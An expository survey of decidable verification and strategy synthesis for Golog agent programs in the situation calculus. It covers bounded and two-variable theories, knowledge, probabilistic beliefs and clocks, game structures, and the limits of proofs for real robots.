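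### Compiling the program into the theory

For many programs, we don't need a special procedure at all, since we can build the program into the action theory and verify the resulting theory alone. De Giacomo and colleagues add a fluent PCEnv(δ, x), which records the remaining program and the pick values. Its successor state axiom follows the program's steps, and every action now has one more precondition, that the program can perform it next. For the clerk, with the labels "start" for the whole loop and "called" for the program after a call, this gives

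    Poss(call(x))   ≡  ∃y PCEnv(start, y)
    Poss(serve(x))  ≡  PCEnv(called, x) ∧ Waiting(x)

After call(Sue), the fact PCEnv(called, Sue) holds, so it is possible to serve Sue if she is waiting, but it is not possible to serve Bill. The executable situations of the new theory are exactly those that the program can produce. PCEnv is a fluent like any other, so comparing the facts of two states also compares their pick values.

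De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the compiled theory satisfies the same mu-calculus formulas as the program if the program is situation-determined, meaning that the actions done so far determine what remains to be run. The clerk's program is situation-determined because call(x) names the person the program picked. The coffee robot running together with its customers is also situation-determined.

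The program

    (a; a) | (a; b)

is not situation-determined. Suppose that action a makes a fluent P true and b makes it false. After the first a, the remaining program is either a or b, depending on which branch the agent chose, and the history doesn't show which. Now take the property

    ⟨−⟩[−]P ∧ ⟨−⟩[−]¬P

The property is that the agent can take a first step after which P must become true, and can also take one after which P must become false. The program satisfies it, because choosing the left branch leaves only a to do, and choosing the right branch leaves only b.

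In the compiled theory, the first a leads to a single situation, in which PCEnv(a) and PCEnv(b) are both true. Both actions are then possible, so neither outcome is certain and the property is false. The theory would describe the program correctly only if a could have either of two effects on PCEnv, but a successor state axiom allows only one result for each action. The situation-determined program a; (a | b) gives the compiled theory exactly the same behaviour, and for that program the property really is false.

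One way around this is to give the first action two names with identical axioms. The program (a₁; a) | (a₂; b) is then situation-determined, and the property's meaning is unchanged because the property's formula doesn't mention actions by name.

Even without such a change, the compiled theory can still be used to check properties that depend only on which situations the program can reach. It correctly determines whether a given sequence of actions is a complete or partial execution of the program, and a safety property AGφ has the same truth value in the compiled theory as in the original program. But dead ends can be missing from the compiled theory. If b were never possible, an agent that chose the right branch of (a; a) | (a; b) would get stuck after the first a, while the compiled theory would still allow a second a.

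The printed construction needs a small correction even for some situation-determined programs. Consider the loop

    loop:
      πx. ¬Waiting(x)?; wait

The action wait does not mention x, so after it PCEnv holds for every value of x that passes the test. Infinitely many people pass, so the compiled theory is no longer bounded and the decision procedure does not apply. Resetting a pick variable to a fixed object once the remaining program no longer uses it prevents this.

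Compilation also helps when only the program limits how many facts hold at a time. Suppose add(x) were possible regardless of how many people were waiting, but the clerk's program always checked for room first. The theory would be unbounded, since its axioms alone allow a list of any length. The compiled theory would allow only what the program does, so it would be bounded, and the check for boundedness could confirm this.

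### Two decidable routes compared

The methods for bounded theories limit how many facts can hold at a time, whereas the two-variable methods limit what the program can refer to and what its formulas can express. The table compares them.

| | Two variables, named objects | Bounded number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks | from a finite list in the program | from the whole infinite domain |
| Effects of actions | local, acyclic or flat | any first-order effects that respect the bound |
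| Formulas | two variables, with counting; fluents with at most two arguments | all of first-order logic; any number of arguments |
| Initial knowledge | any sentences in C2 | any first-order sentences that imply the bound |
| Facts at one time | no limit, even infinitely many | at most b per fluent |
| Properties | CTL\* | mu-calculus |
| Proved cost | at most 2-NEXPTIME, for local effects | exponential in b, for theories without a program |
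| How to tell that a theory qualifies | by its syntax | by a decidable check, given b and a bounded start |

The warehouse example requires the approach for bounded theories because the robot handles items that nobody could list in advance. The example of a fire spreading from room to room also requires it, since the fire's axiom is neither acyclic nor flat. If the building has a limited number of rooms and doors, the burning rooms can be arranged in only finitely many ways. Boundedness also helps with the robot that wanders from door to door in search of a laboratory. The graph method's labels never converged when the building could be any size, but a bounded theory leaves only finitely many buildings to consider.

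In the server example, by contrast, any number of processes can run on a virtual machine, so the theory is unbounded. It is acyclic, however, so the two-variable approach applies. This approach is also better when the initial knowledge covers the whole infinite domain, such as when everybody not on a certain list is known to be allowed to enter the building. A fluent for being allowed to enter would hold for infinitely many people. Sometimes rephrasing the theory avoids this, here by using a fluent for the people who are not allowed in.

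If a theory satisfies both sets of restrictions, the programmer can use either method. For example, both work for the dish robot with two dishes and two rooms if at most b dishes are dirty at the start. The bounded method requires a lot of computation when b is large because it distinguishes every arrangement of the facts, while the two-variable method distinguishes only what its finite set of sentences can express.

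Neither approach covers a coffee robot with an unlimited queue and customers who are not known in advance. Its program picks from an infinite domain, and the number of waiting requests has no bound. Verifying such a program still requires a proof by hand or the graph method, which may never terminate.

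## Programs with sensing, uncertain effects or deadlines

So far, every test in a program has been about the actual state of the office, so the coffee robot's test for an empty queue succeeds exactly if the queue is empty. A real robot can only test what it knows. Its sensors may be wrong, its actions may fail, and its customers may care how long the coffee takes. To cover such cases, a configuration needs a further component, such as the agent's knowledge, a probability distribution or the values of some clocks. Probability distributions and clocks can take infinitely many values even if the office has only a few states, so the restrictions of the previous sections are no longer enough for them. Knowledge is easier to handle, because with finitely many states there are only finitely many sets of states that the agent can consider possible.

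### Acting only on what the agent knows

Suppose a robot stands in front of a door that opens either by pushing or by pulling, and it does not know which. The action push is possible exactly if P holds, pull is possible exactly if P does not hold, and either one opens the door. The theory then entails

    ∃a( Poss(a) ∧ [a]Open )

In every world that satisfies the axioms, some possible action opens the door. But the theory doesn't entail that push is possible or that pull is, so a robot that performs only actions it knows to be possible can't do anything.

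The example, without the door, comes from De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2015), *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs*, which extends their 2014 conference paper of the same title. They treat the action theory as the agent's own beliefs, which they assume to be true. In an online execution, the agent performs an action only if its theory entails that the action is possible. The runs in the earlier sections were offline executions, in which each action only has to be possible in fact.

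Their property language is the mu-calculus with two changes. The basic formulas have the form holds(φ), which is true if the theory entails φ in the current situation, and ⟨−⟩ and [−] range only over actions that the agent knows to be possible. At the door, holds(P ∨ ¬P) is true, but holds(P) ∨ holds(¬P) and ⟨−⟩holds(Open) are both false.

Not knowing everything does not always stop the agent. In their factory example, item I₃ is either heavy or fragile, and the agent does not know which. Robot R₁ can lift heavy items and R₂ can lift fragile ones. Either robot may try to move any item, but an attempt by the wrong robot has no effect. The agent can ship an item only if it knows that there is one at the shipping dock. The plan is to let both robots try:

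| After | If I₃ is heavy | If I₃ is fragile | Does the agent know it can ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | in storage | in storage | no |
| R₁ tries to move I₃ to the dock | at the dock | in storage | no |
| R₂ tries to move I₃ to the dock | at the dock | at the dock | yes |

The agent never finds out whether I₃ is heavy, but it can still ship it. In this theory, the formula

    EF holds( ¬∃x∃l At(x, l) )

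is true, which means that the agent has a way to reach a point where it knows that the factory is empty.

Verifying such formulas over online executions is decidable if the theory is bounded by some b, in the same sense as in the previous section. The bound applies to each world separately, and the agent may consider infinitely many worlds possible. In a variant of the factory example, the agent knows that there is one more item in storage but not which one. Infinitely many objects could be that item, but each world has only one such item, so the theory is bounded.

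The proof uses progression, which means computing the agent's beliefs after an action from its beliefs before it. In general, the result needs second-order logic, but for a bounded theory one can write the beliefs as a finite list of cases. Each case specifies all the facts, up to the names of unknown objects, and an action updates each case separately, as in the two middle columns of the table. Belief states that differ only in the names of objects not mentioned in the theory count as the same state, so finitely many remain and an ordinary model checker can search them.

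### Sensing

The agent in the factory has no sensors, so its actions alone determine what it believes. With sensing, its beliefs also depend on the sensing results. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi proved a decidability theorem for this case in *Bounded Epistemic Situation Calculus Theories* (2013). They add a relation K to the situation calculus, where K(s′, s) means that in situation s the agent considers s′ possible. Knows φ is true in s if φ holds in every situation the agent considers possible in s. After a sensing action, the agent drops the situations in which the result would have been different.

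Their example is a hunter who looks for a monster called a wumpus in a dungeon with 8 × 8 cells. He starts at ⟨0,0⟩ and knows that the wumpus is in one of the other 63 cells. It is in fact at ⟨1,1⟩, so this formula is true at the start:

    LocW(⟨1,1⟩) ∧ ¬Knows LocW(⟨1,1⟩)

The action smell returns 1 if the wumpus is in a neighbouring cell and 0 otherwise. At ⟨0,0⟩ it returns 0, which rules out ⟨1,0⟩ and ⟨0,1⟩ and leaves 61 cells. At ⟨1,0⟩ it returns 1, which leaves only ⟨2,0⟩ and ⟨1,1⟩. If the hunter then goes back and smells at ⟨0,1⟩, the result is 1 again, so he knows the wumpus is at ⟨1,1⟩.

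A theory is e-bounded by b if, in every executable situation, there are at most b tuples per fluent that the agent considers possible members of that fluent. The bound counts tuples across all the agent's alternatives together. The wumpus theory is e-bounded by 64, even though the hunter may visit infinitely many dungeons, because he forgets each one when he enters the next. The factory with the unidentified item is not e-bounded, because the agent considers infinitely many objects possible. An e-bounded theory can't include a property if there are infinitely many objects for which the agent doesn't know whether they have it.

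De Giacomo and colleagues prove that verification over e-bounded theories is decidable for a mu-calculus with the operator Knows, even if the initial situation is only partly specified. A practical way to show that a theory is e-bounded is to show that the agent's initial knowledge is e-bounded and that the axioms about the world keep any bounded initial situation bounded.

One of their example properties is that, as long as the wumpus is alive, the hunter can eventually know that he has killed it:

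    AG( AliveW ⊃ EF Knows ¬AliveW )

The hunter can ensure this without smelling anything by shooting up the first column, then walking up it and shooting along every row. He could also walk into the wumpus and die before shooting, but the formula would still be true, because the printed preconditions do not require the hunter to be alive, so he can still shoot. If they did, the formula would be false.

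The operators ⟨−⟩ and E in this logic range over all possible actions, whether or not the agent knows that they are possible. For the robot at the door, ⟨−⟩Open would therefore be true. Checking that the agent can work out for itself how to reach a goal requires the logic for online executions.

Both theorems are about action theories, and the papers of 2013 and 2014 leave programs to future work. For programs, there is the result by Zarrieß and Claßen (2015) that verifying LTL properties is decidable over the description logic ALCOK. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* describes its setting as similar to that of the two-variable results. ALCOK extends ALC with names for individuals and an operator K for what the agent knows, so a dish robot's program could contain

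    if K Dirty(d₁) then load(d₁) else check(d₁)

If d₁ is dirty but the robot has not looked at it yet, Dirty(d₁) is true and K Dirty(d₁) is false, so the robot checks the dish. It also checks the dish if it knows that d₁ is clean, because K Dirty(d₁) is false then too. One could verify the property G( Dirty(d₁) ⊃ F K Dirty(d₁) ), meaning that whenever the dish is dirty, the robot eventually knows it.

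### Uncertain effects and degrees of belief

In decision-theoretic Golog, actions have random outcomes, but the agent sees each outcome when it happens. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* reports that Claßen and Zarrieß (2017) proved verification decidable for such programs, and the result covers acyclic theories. The properties are in PRCTL, a version of CTL with probabilities and rewards. For example,

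    P≥0.95[ F ¬Waiting(Sue) ]

means that Sue gets her coffee with a probability of at least 95 percent. Since the agent can observe everything relevant, its state consists of the same facts as before, and the model checker only has to add up probabilities.

This changes if the agent cannot see the outcomes. A belief program is a Golog program whose tests refer to the agent's degrees of belief. Liu and Lakemeyer's example is a robot on a line that looks for coffee at position 2. It starts at position 0 or somewhere to the left of it, but believes that it is at 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each. The action east(1) moves it one unit with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it is, and the robot does not notice the difference. Its sensor detects coffee with probability 0.8 at position 2, with probability 0.1 at positions 1 and 3, and never anywhere else. The robot wrongly believes that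 the sensor is perfect. With h for its position, the program is

    while B(h = 2) < 1:
      while Conf(h, 0.5) ≤ 0.5:
        sense
      east(1)

B(h = 2) is the robot's degree of belief that it is at position 2. Conf(h, 0.5) is its degree of belief that it is within 0.5 of its expected position. The program makes the robot sense until it is fairly sure where it is, then move, and stop when it is certain it has reached the coffee.

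At the start, the expected position is 0.5, and both 0 and 1 are within 0.5 of it, so the robot moves at once. It now believes that it is at 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and has to sense. If the sensor detects coffee, the robot becomes certain that it is at 2, because it thinks that its sensor is perfect and responds only there. But if it started at 0, it can't be further than 1 after one move, and the probability of this mistake is 1/2 · 0.1 = 0.05.

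The property language is a variant of PCTL, which is PRCTL without the rewards. A formula P_I[Ψ] is true if the probability of Ψ is in the interval I for every way of making the program's choices that depends only on the agent's beliefs. One of Liu and Lakemeyer's examples is

    P≥0.05[ F≤2 B(h = 2 : 1) ]

The formula means that, with a probability of at least 0.05, the robot is certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. The formula is false because the robot may have started further to the left, where the sensor detects nothing after one move. If the robot were known to start at 0, the formula would be true, although the robot would be mistaken on every run that satisfies it. The basic formulas in this language are only about beliefs, so the language can't express that the robot really is at the coffee.

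Verifying belief programs is undecidable even without the pick operator and with fluents that have no arguments. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are finite automata that move to a random next state for each letter they read. No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton and every number ξ, whether some word takes it to an accepting state with probability at least ξ. Liu and Lakemeyer write a program that chooses one letter after another, and the agent's belief about the current state then matches the automaton's probabilities exactly. The formula

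    P=0[ F B(accepting) ≥ ξ ]

is true exactly if there is no such word. (The printed proof uses P>0 and takes it to mean that some word exists, but by the paper's definition it would have to hold for every way of choosing letters.)

The difficulty arises because a belief is a probability. Even if the world has only two states, an agent may assign one of them probability 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, so there are infinitely many belief states.

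In this proof, the effects are context-free, but the probability of an outcome depends on the current state. The problem is still undecidable if these probabilities are fixed and the effects may depend locally on the state. This version excludes sensors, because a sensor's reports have to depend on the state. It is open whether the problem is decidable if neither the probabilities nor the effects depend on the state.

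Liu and Lakemeyer get a decidable case by restricting the property instead of the theory. The formula may contain "next" and "until within k steps", but no unlimited "until" and no probability operator inside another one, so only action sequences of up to k steps matter. Each action must also have finitely many outcomes, and the agent must initially give positive probability to only finitely many states. The possible initial worlds then fall into finitely many types, as in the two-variable method, and existing probabilistic model checkers can handle the finite system for each type. The coffee example has three types, in which the robot starts at 0, at −1, or further left. The formula with F≤2 is in this class, but P=1[ F B(h = 2 : 1) ], which requires that the robot almost certainly becomes sure at some point of having reached the coffee, is not.

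### Real-valued time

Time causes a similar problem. The usual way to add it to the situation calculus is to give each action a real-valued time, and a single real number can also store an unlimited amount of information. One could count in discrete steps instead, such as whole seconds, but then someone has to choose the step size.

Hofmann, Schupp and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories*, studied reachability, the question whether some executable situation satisfies a given formula. Without time, this is easy to decide for finitely many objects. They prove that it becomes undecidable in each of these three cases:

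- Fluents may have real values, and actions may do arithmetic with them. Two such fluents can serve as the counters of a Minsky machine.
- The values may not exceed 2. A fluent can still represent the counter value u as 2^(1−u), so that 0, 1 and 2 become 2, 1 and 1/2. Halving the fluent adds one to the counter, doubling it subtracts one, and the counter is zero if the fluent equals 2.
- There are no real-valued fluents at all, only times attached to actions. The time since a process started then works like a clock, and a precondition can require that two such times add up to exactly 1. Bérard and Dufourd had shown that four clocks and conditions of this kind are enough to make the problem undecidable.

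In all three cases, the difficulty comes from calculating with times. Hofmann and colleagues therefore borrow clocks from timed automata, a standard model for systems with real-time conditions. A clock is a fluent that starts at zero. Only the action wait(t) takes time, and it adds t to every clock. Every other action leaves each clock unchanged or resets it to zero. Formulas may compare a clock with a natural number but may not add or subtract clocks.

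With these restrictions, the exact clock values don't matter. If the largest number in any comparison is 2, a clock is in one of six ranges: 0, between 0 and 1, 1, between 1 and 2, 2, and above 2. With several clocks, the order of their fractional parts also matters, because it determines which clock reaches the next whole number first. If two clocks show 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the second reaches 1 before the first. Situations that agree on the facts, the ranges and this order belong to the same class. They satisfy the same formulas and have matching next steps, and there are only finitely many classes. For wait, the algorithm only has to try one waiting time for each class that can come next. Starting from 0.3 and 0.7, it would try 0.3, which takes the second clock to exactly 1, then 0.5, which takes it past 1 while the first is still below 1, then 0.7, which takes the first clock to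 1, and so on.

Reachability is therefore decidable for theories with clocks, finitely many objects and a completely known initial state. In the paper's example, a robot brews coffee and pours it into two mugs. Brewing takes at least one unit of time, and the coffee is strong if it takes at least two. The formula

    c_glob ≤ 1 ∧ Strong(Mug₁)

where c_glob is a clock that nothing resets, is unreachable, since strong coffee can't be ready after one unit. It is possible, however, that only the first mug gets strong coffee. The robot brews weak coffee in the pot and strong coffee directly in the mug, which the axioms allow.

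It is also decidable whether a Golog program has a realization, which is a choice of actions and waiting times that leads to a legal end. One program in the paper brews a pot of strong coffee and fills both mugs from it. This program has a realization, but it no longer has one if it ends with a test that only the first mug contains strong coffee, because it brews only once.

### Checking a deadline

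A deadline for the coffee robot would be that every request leads to a delivery within ten minutes. In a metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators, this is

    G( Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F≤10 Occ(bringCoffee(p)) )

The theorems about clocks are not about such formulas, but part of this one reduces to a question that they do answer. Give each person p a clock c(p) that a new request resets, and add a fluent that records late deliveries:

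    □ [a]Late(p) ≡ ( a = bringCoffee(p) ∧ c(p) > 10 ) ∨ Late(p)

For a terminating program δ, one can then check whether δ; (∃p Late(p))? has a realization. If it has none, no complete execution of δ contains a late delivery.

This does not mean that everybody gets coffee on time, because a theory with clocks always allows waiting for any length of time, and nothing forces the robot to act before a clock passes 10. If the program tests c(p) ≤ 10 before each delivery, a robot that has waited too long gets stuck and delivers nothing. The check ignores that execution because it is not complete. The method is better suited to showing that a schedule exists, such as one in which everybody on the list gets coffee within ten minutes.

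An endless program never reaches a legal end, so it has no realization whether or not it delivers on time. But the algorithm builds a finite graph for endless programs too, and one could search it directly for a configuration in which Late(p) is true. The list of customers must still be finite and fixed in advance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest bounded theories and the two-variable fragment as ways to lift that restriction in future work.

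## Choices left to the agent and choices made by the environment

When Hofmann and colleagues look for a realization of a program with clocks, they assume that the agent controls every action. Checking a property on all runs instead requires it to hold for every choice in the program, including bad ones that the agent has no reason to make. Most robots that work among people fall between these extremes, since the robot makes some of the choices and the people make the others.

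De Giacomo and colleagues, in their 2010 paper on game structures, have an example with a child who asks its mother for candy. Slightly simplified, the program is

    while ¬Accepted:
      sleep | (request; answer)

    answer:  if LastRejected then accept else (accept | reject)

The child chooses between sleeping and asking, and the mother chooses the answer, but she never refuses twice in a row. Now compare her with a stricter mother, whose answer is always accept | reject:

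| Question | Mother who refuses at most once in a row | Mother who may refuse forever |
|---|---|---|
| Does the child get candy on all runs? (AF Accepted) | no | no |
| Does it get candy on some run? (EF Accepted) | yes | yes |
| Does candy always remain possible? (AG EF Accepted) | yes | yes |
| Can the child make sure of getting candy? | yes | no |

The first answer is "no" even for the kinder mother because the child may sleep forever. Only the last question has different answers for the two mothers. In this example, one could delete sleep from the program and then check all runs. But the right choice often depends on what the environment has done so far, and someone has to work out what that choice is.

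### A program as a game

In a game structure, every action belongs to an agent, and only one agent can act in each situation. The predicate Legal holds for histories that follow the rules. Simultaneous moves are modeled as agents committing to their moves one after another, and an extra player decides who moves when that is left to chance. The environment can be one of the agents, even if it has no aims. Treating it as an opponent means only that a guarantee must hold whatever it does.

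The basic formula of the property language concerns a group G of agents. Write Can(G) X φ for it. If the agent whose turn it is belongs to G, the formula is true when some legal action leads to φ. If that agent is outside G, every legal action must lead to φ. If nobody can move, the formula is false. The operators for longer stretches are fixpoints, as in the mu-calculus:

    G can achieve φ:    μZ. φ ∨ Can(G) X Z
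    G can maintain φ:   νZ. φ ∧ Can(G) X Z

This follows alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a logic for reasoning about what groups of agents can ensure. De Giacomo and colleagues add first-order quantifiers and allow infinitely many states.

The language is tried on tic-tac-toe. Neither player can force a win from the empty board, but X can force one after taking the centre if O replies in the middle of the top row. The printed successor state axiom doesn't describe this game correctly, because it leaves a cell blank after a player marks it. O could then mark X's cells but never block X, so X could force a win from the empty board by marking any three cells in a row. The axiom needs a clause that makes a marked cell no longer blank.

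For games that are easier to write as procedures, the paper introduces GameGolog, in which each choice names the agent who makes it, as in [Agt δ₁ | δ₂]. Making a choice adds an action to the history, such as left(Agt) or right(Agt), so the history always determines the remaining program, as it did for (a; a) | (a; b) once the first actions of the two branches had different names.

The verification procedure labels the characteristic graph, as in 2008, and only the pre-image changes. Each node now belongs to one agent. For an edge with variables x, condition ω and action t, the label at a node is

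    node of an agent in G:     for some edge,  ∃x( ω ∧ R[[t]φ] )
    node of any other agent:   some edge is possible, and
                               for every edge,  ∀x( ω ⊃ R[[t]φ] )

Here are the labels for the question of whether the child can get candy from the kinder mother. They omit the separate choice actions because the next action already shows each choice.

| Iteration | Start of the loop | After a request |
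|---|---|---|
| Start | Accepted | Accepted |
| 1 | Accepted | Accepted or LastRejected |
| 2 | Accepted or LastRejected | Accepted or LastRejected |
| 3 | Accepted or LastRejected | always |
| 4 | always | always |
| 5 | unchanged | unchanged |

The child can therefore secure the candy from any starting point. The labels also contain the strategy. The label at the start of the loop grows in the second and fourth iterations because of the edge for request, and never because of the edge for sleep, so the child should ask. With the stricter mother, a refusal leads back to where the child was, so the labels don't change, and the procedure stops after one iteration with the answer that the child can secure the candy only if the mother has already accepted.

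The third mother in the paper may be insensitive, in which case she can refuse forever. The theory leaves open whether she is. The label at the start of the loop becomes Accepted ∨ ¬Insensitive. The theory doesn't entail that the child can succeed, but it does entail that the child can succeed if and only if the mother is not insensitive.

In the paper's version, mother and child are two concurrent programs, and the environment decides which moves next. As printed, this lets the environment choose the child's program every time, so the mother never answers and the child can't guarantee getting anything, even from the kinder mother. An earlier treatment of the same problem gave the environment's program priority, which would force an answer to each request. The 2010 paper drops the priorities, but its claims need them or an equivalent rule.

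As with the graph method, the procedure may not stop, but if it does, its answer is correct. Kmiec (2013) implemented a fixpoint verifier for game structures and GameGolog programs that lets the user restrict the agents' actions to guide the search. *Situation Calculus Game Structures and GDL*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce, covers games in which all players move at the same time. Xiong and Liu treat strategies as objects that formulas can refer to, and identify a decidable fragment modelled on bounded action theories.

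### Computing a strategy for a temporal goal

Synthesis is the task of computing a strategy, not just showing that one exists. In *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, Hofmann and Claßen solve it for Golog programs with goals in LTLf, which is LTL on finite runs. On a finite run, Xφ also requires a next action to exist, and FGφ means that φ holds at the end.

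Each of the program's actions belongs to either the agent or the environment. A policy maps the initial world, the history and the remaining program to a set of actions, and the environment picks the next action from this set. The set must include every environment action that the program allows at that point, so the agent can exclude only its own actions. The set may be empty only if the program may end there. The environment can thus act many times in a row, whereas most work on synthesis makes the two sides take turns.

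The environment may stop the run at any point where the program may end and the policy offers none of the agent's actions. A policy is terminating if every infinite run that follows it reaches such points infinitely often. Hofmann and Claßen assume that the environment eventually stops the run, and require the goal to hold on every run that ends this way.

The usual approach to LTLf synthesis turns the goal into a finite automaton. Hofmann and Claßen instead track the goal while they build the game, by splitting it into what must hold now and what must hold after the next action. For the goal that everything is clean at the end, the split is

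    FG Clean  =  (Clean, and the run ends here)
                 or (Clean, and next: G Clean)
                 or (next: FG Clean)

If something is dirty, only the last line remains open. If nothing is, all three do, and the run may end successfully.

A state of the game has four parts: the type of the initial world, the accumulated effects, the remaining program and the open alternatives for the goal. Each part has finitely many values if the formulas are in C2, the axioms are acyclic and the program names all its objects, so synthesis is decidable under these restrictions. The first three parts come from the finite system for verification. The implementation starts with coarse types instead of computing full types in advance, and splits a type only when the construction reaches a condition whose truth the type does not determine.

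The algorithm then works backwards from states in which the program may end with the goal satisfied. It counts an earlier state as good if all the environment's actions there lead to states already known to be good or, when the environment can't act, if at least one of the agent's actions does. Some successful endings are unsafe places to stop because the environment may then put down another dirty dish. The algorithm therefore guesses a set of endings and checks that the agent can return to the set after anything the environment does. In the worst case it tries every subset of the endings.

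Where the program may end with the goal unmet, the agent has to act, or the environment can stop the run there. One step of the printed algorithm checks only that the agent has some action left. It should check that at least one of those actions leads to a good state.

### Dishes and boxes

The first experiment uses a version of the dish robot that may stop after any round. The environment puts used dishes in rooms, each dish at most once. The goal is that no dirty dishes are left at the end. Some runs fail because the robot stops early or keeps picking the wrong room, but the robot can guarantee the goal through its choices.

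In the second experiment, a robot moves boxes between two shelves. A box may contain any number of objects, and the theory does not specify which of them are fragile. The box may fall after the robot takes it, which breaks every fragile object inside unless the robot has added bubble wrap. The goal is for everything in the first box to be unbroken and on the second shelf at some point.

| Task | Size | States in the game | States in the strategy | Time in seconds |
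|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | 1 room, 1 dish | 22 | 16 | 2.6 |
| Dishes | 1 room, 2 dishes | 150 | 128 | 155.4 |
| Dishes | 2 rooms, 1 dish | 109 | 87 | 69.0 |
| Dishes | 3 rooms, 1 dish | 483 | 413 | 1,885.7 |
| Boxes | 1 box | 162 | 46 | 11.8 |
| Boxes | 2 boxes | 7,584 | 2,038 | 13,328.9 |

Two rooms with two dishes, or one room with three, exceeded the two-hour limit, and three boxes exceeded four hours. These are very small problems, run on an ordinary laptop processor. Hofmann and Claßen attribute part of the growth to symmetry, because the system considers every order in which the robot could handle the boxes even though the order makes no difference. The thesis *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* reports that synthesis with timing constraints is decidable but also scales poorly.

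The boxes also show a limit of the definition, which allows a policy to depend on the initial world even if the robot does not know which world it is in. A policy that adds bubble wrap only if the box contains something fragile is acceptable, although this robot cannot find out whether it does. A policy that always adds bubble wrap is also acceptable, and it is the only one of the two that the robot can use. Likewise, for the door that opens either by pushing or by pulling, a policy that does whichever works would count as a solution.

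### A strategy and a verified program as guarantees

If a property holds on all runs, the interpreter may settle the program's choices in any way, for example by always taking the option that uses the fewest resources. A strategy guarantees the property only on runs that follow it, so the robot has to follow it at every step. A strategy is also harder to inspect than a program. The dish robot's program is a few lines long, while its strategy for one room and two dishes has 128 states, which few people will check by hand.

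A strategy also keeps working if the programmer gives the robot a new option, because it never uses that option. A property that held on all runs may then fail, so its proof has to be redone. A new option for the environment can invalidate both guarantees.

If a property fails on some run, the robot may still be able to guarantee it by choosing its actions well. If no strategy guarantees the property, the programmer has to change the program, weaken the goal or assume more about the environment.

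### The program as the goal

One can also drop the separate temporal goal and ask only that the agent bring the program to a legal end, whatever the environment does. The tests in the program then express what the agent has to achieve. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Synthesis for Golog Specifications in the Propositional Situation Calculus*, study this for theories with finitely many facts and no quantification over objects. Each action of the agent has finitely many outcomes, and the environment chooses among them. For example, a tyre may go flat during a drive:

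    (move; flat?; changeTyre) | (move; ¬flat?)

Both branches begin with the same action, and the environment's choice determines which one the agent is in, so the agent doesn't have to decide in advance. The paper requires that whenever two branches share a first action, the conditions for taking them or for continuing afterwards contradict each other. This can be checked without looking at the action theory.

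With procedures that call themselves only as their last step, such programs can describe exactly the same sets of finite runs as LDLf, an extension of LTLf with regular expressions. A program's graph grows only polynomially with the program's length, whereas an LDLf formula may need a deterministic automaton of doubly exponential size. De Giacomo and colleagues report that experiments confirm the programs' advantage. Much of this advantage arises because the programmer has already written the goal in a form that leaves only one continuation open at each point. Their translation from automata to programs gives each state of the automaton its own procedure, so a short formula can still turn into an enormous program. The graph must also be combined with the domain, where 30 independent facts already allow about a billion states.

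For objects without a fixed list, there is De Giacomo, Lespérance and Mancanelli, in *Strategic Reasoning over Golog Programs in the Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*. Their procedure finds only correct strategies but may miss some, since the general problem is undecidable. Their example is a coffee robot in a building with locked doors. The robot can press a button to have a door opened, but the environment chooses which door. Write Ready(r) if the door of office r is open and r has had no coffee yet. The program is

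    ( pickup; (pressButton; ∃r Ready(r)?)*; πr. Ready(r)?; deliver(r) )*;
    ∀r Delivered(r)?

The program can get stuck if the robot delivers coffee as soon as a door opens. Suppose the robot serves office A, fetches another coffee and presses the button, and the environment opens A's door again. No open office is waiting for coffee, so the test after the button fails and the program cannot continue. The robot can avoid this by pressing the button in the first round until every door is open, because the test always succeeds while an open office is still waiting. The paper assumes a limit on how often the same door can open. With m offices and a limit of c, the robot needs at most (m − 1)·c + 1 presses, which is five for three offices and a limit of two.

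The printed rule for the program's graph mistakenly lets the first part of a sequence take a step only if that part is not yet allowed to end. A loop is always allowed to end, so the robot in this program could never begin. The 2026 paper on the propositional case states the rule without this condition.

De Giacomo and colleagues also let the programmer describe the environment in a separate program. In Hofmann and Claßen's approach, one program restricts both the agent and the environment. In the warehouse program, a box can fall only between when the robot takes it and when the robot drives off, so the strategy is not guaranteed to handle a box that falls on the way. With two programs, the programmer can change the assumptions about the environment without changing the robot's instructions, and vice versa.

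## What a verified program guarantees on a real robot

When a verifier confirms a property of the coffee robot's program, every run that the program and the action theory allow has that property. Tests on the robot can't establish this, since they cover only finitely many customers and sequences of events. But a run is a sequence of named actions in a logical model, so the proof applies to the office only if what happens there matches one of the runs.

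### What the proof takes for granted

The axioms have to describe each action's preconditions and effects correctly. Suppose the gripper sometimes closes beside the cup. After pickupCoffee, the axiom makes HoldingCoffee true, so the program continues with bringCoffee(Sue), and the robot arrives at Sue's desk without the coffee. The log of actions still satisfies both the safety property about selected customers and the liveness property, because both depend only on which actions have occurred.

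One can include such failures in the theory. Let drop be an exogenous action that is possible whenever the robot holds a cup and makes HoldingCoffee false. The original program then gets stuck after a drop, since bringCoffee(p) requires coffee, and a check of AG¬Fail finds this. The programmer can repair it by replacing pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p) with

    pickupCoffee*; bringCoffee(p)

The robot can pick up a cup only with an empty hand and deliver only with a full one, so it now fetches a new cup after each drop. But now the liveness property fails. On one run, the robot drops every cup meant for Bill while Sue waits in the queue forever. Only a weaker formula holds:

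    A( FG ¬Occ(drop)  ⊃  G( Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F Occ(selectRequest(p)) ) )

The verified property requires service only if the robot eventually stops dropping objects. Whether it stops depends on the gripper and cannot be determined by a proof about the program.

The theory also has to include every outside event that matters. In the model, the coffee machine always works. If the real one runs out of beans, the robot stands in front of it and nobody gets coffee, even though the liveness proof is correct. If runOut and refill were added as exogenous actions, a verifier would find this run, and the programmer would have to assume explicitly that somebody refills the machine.

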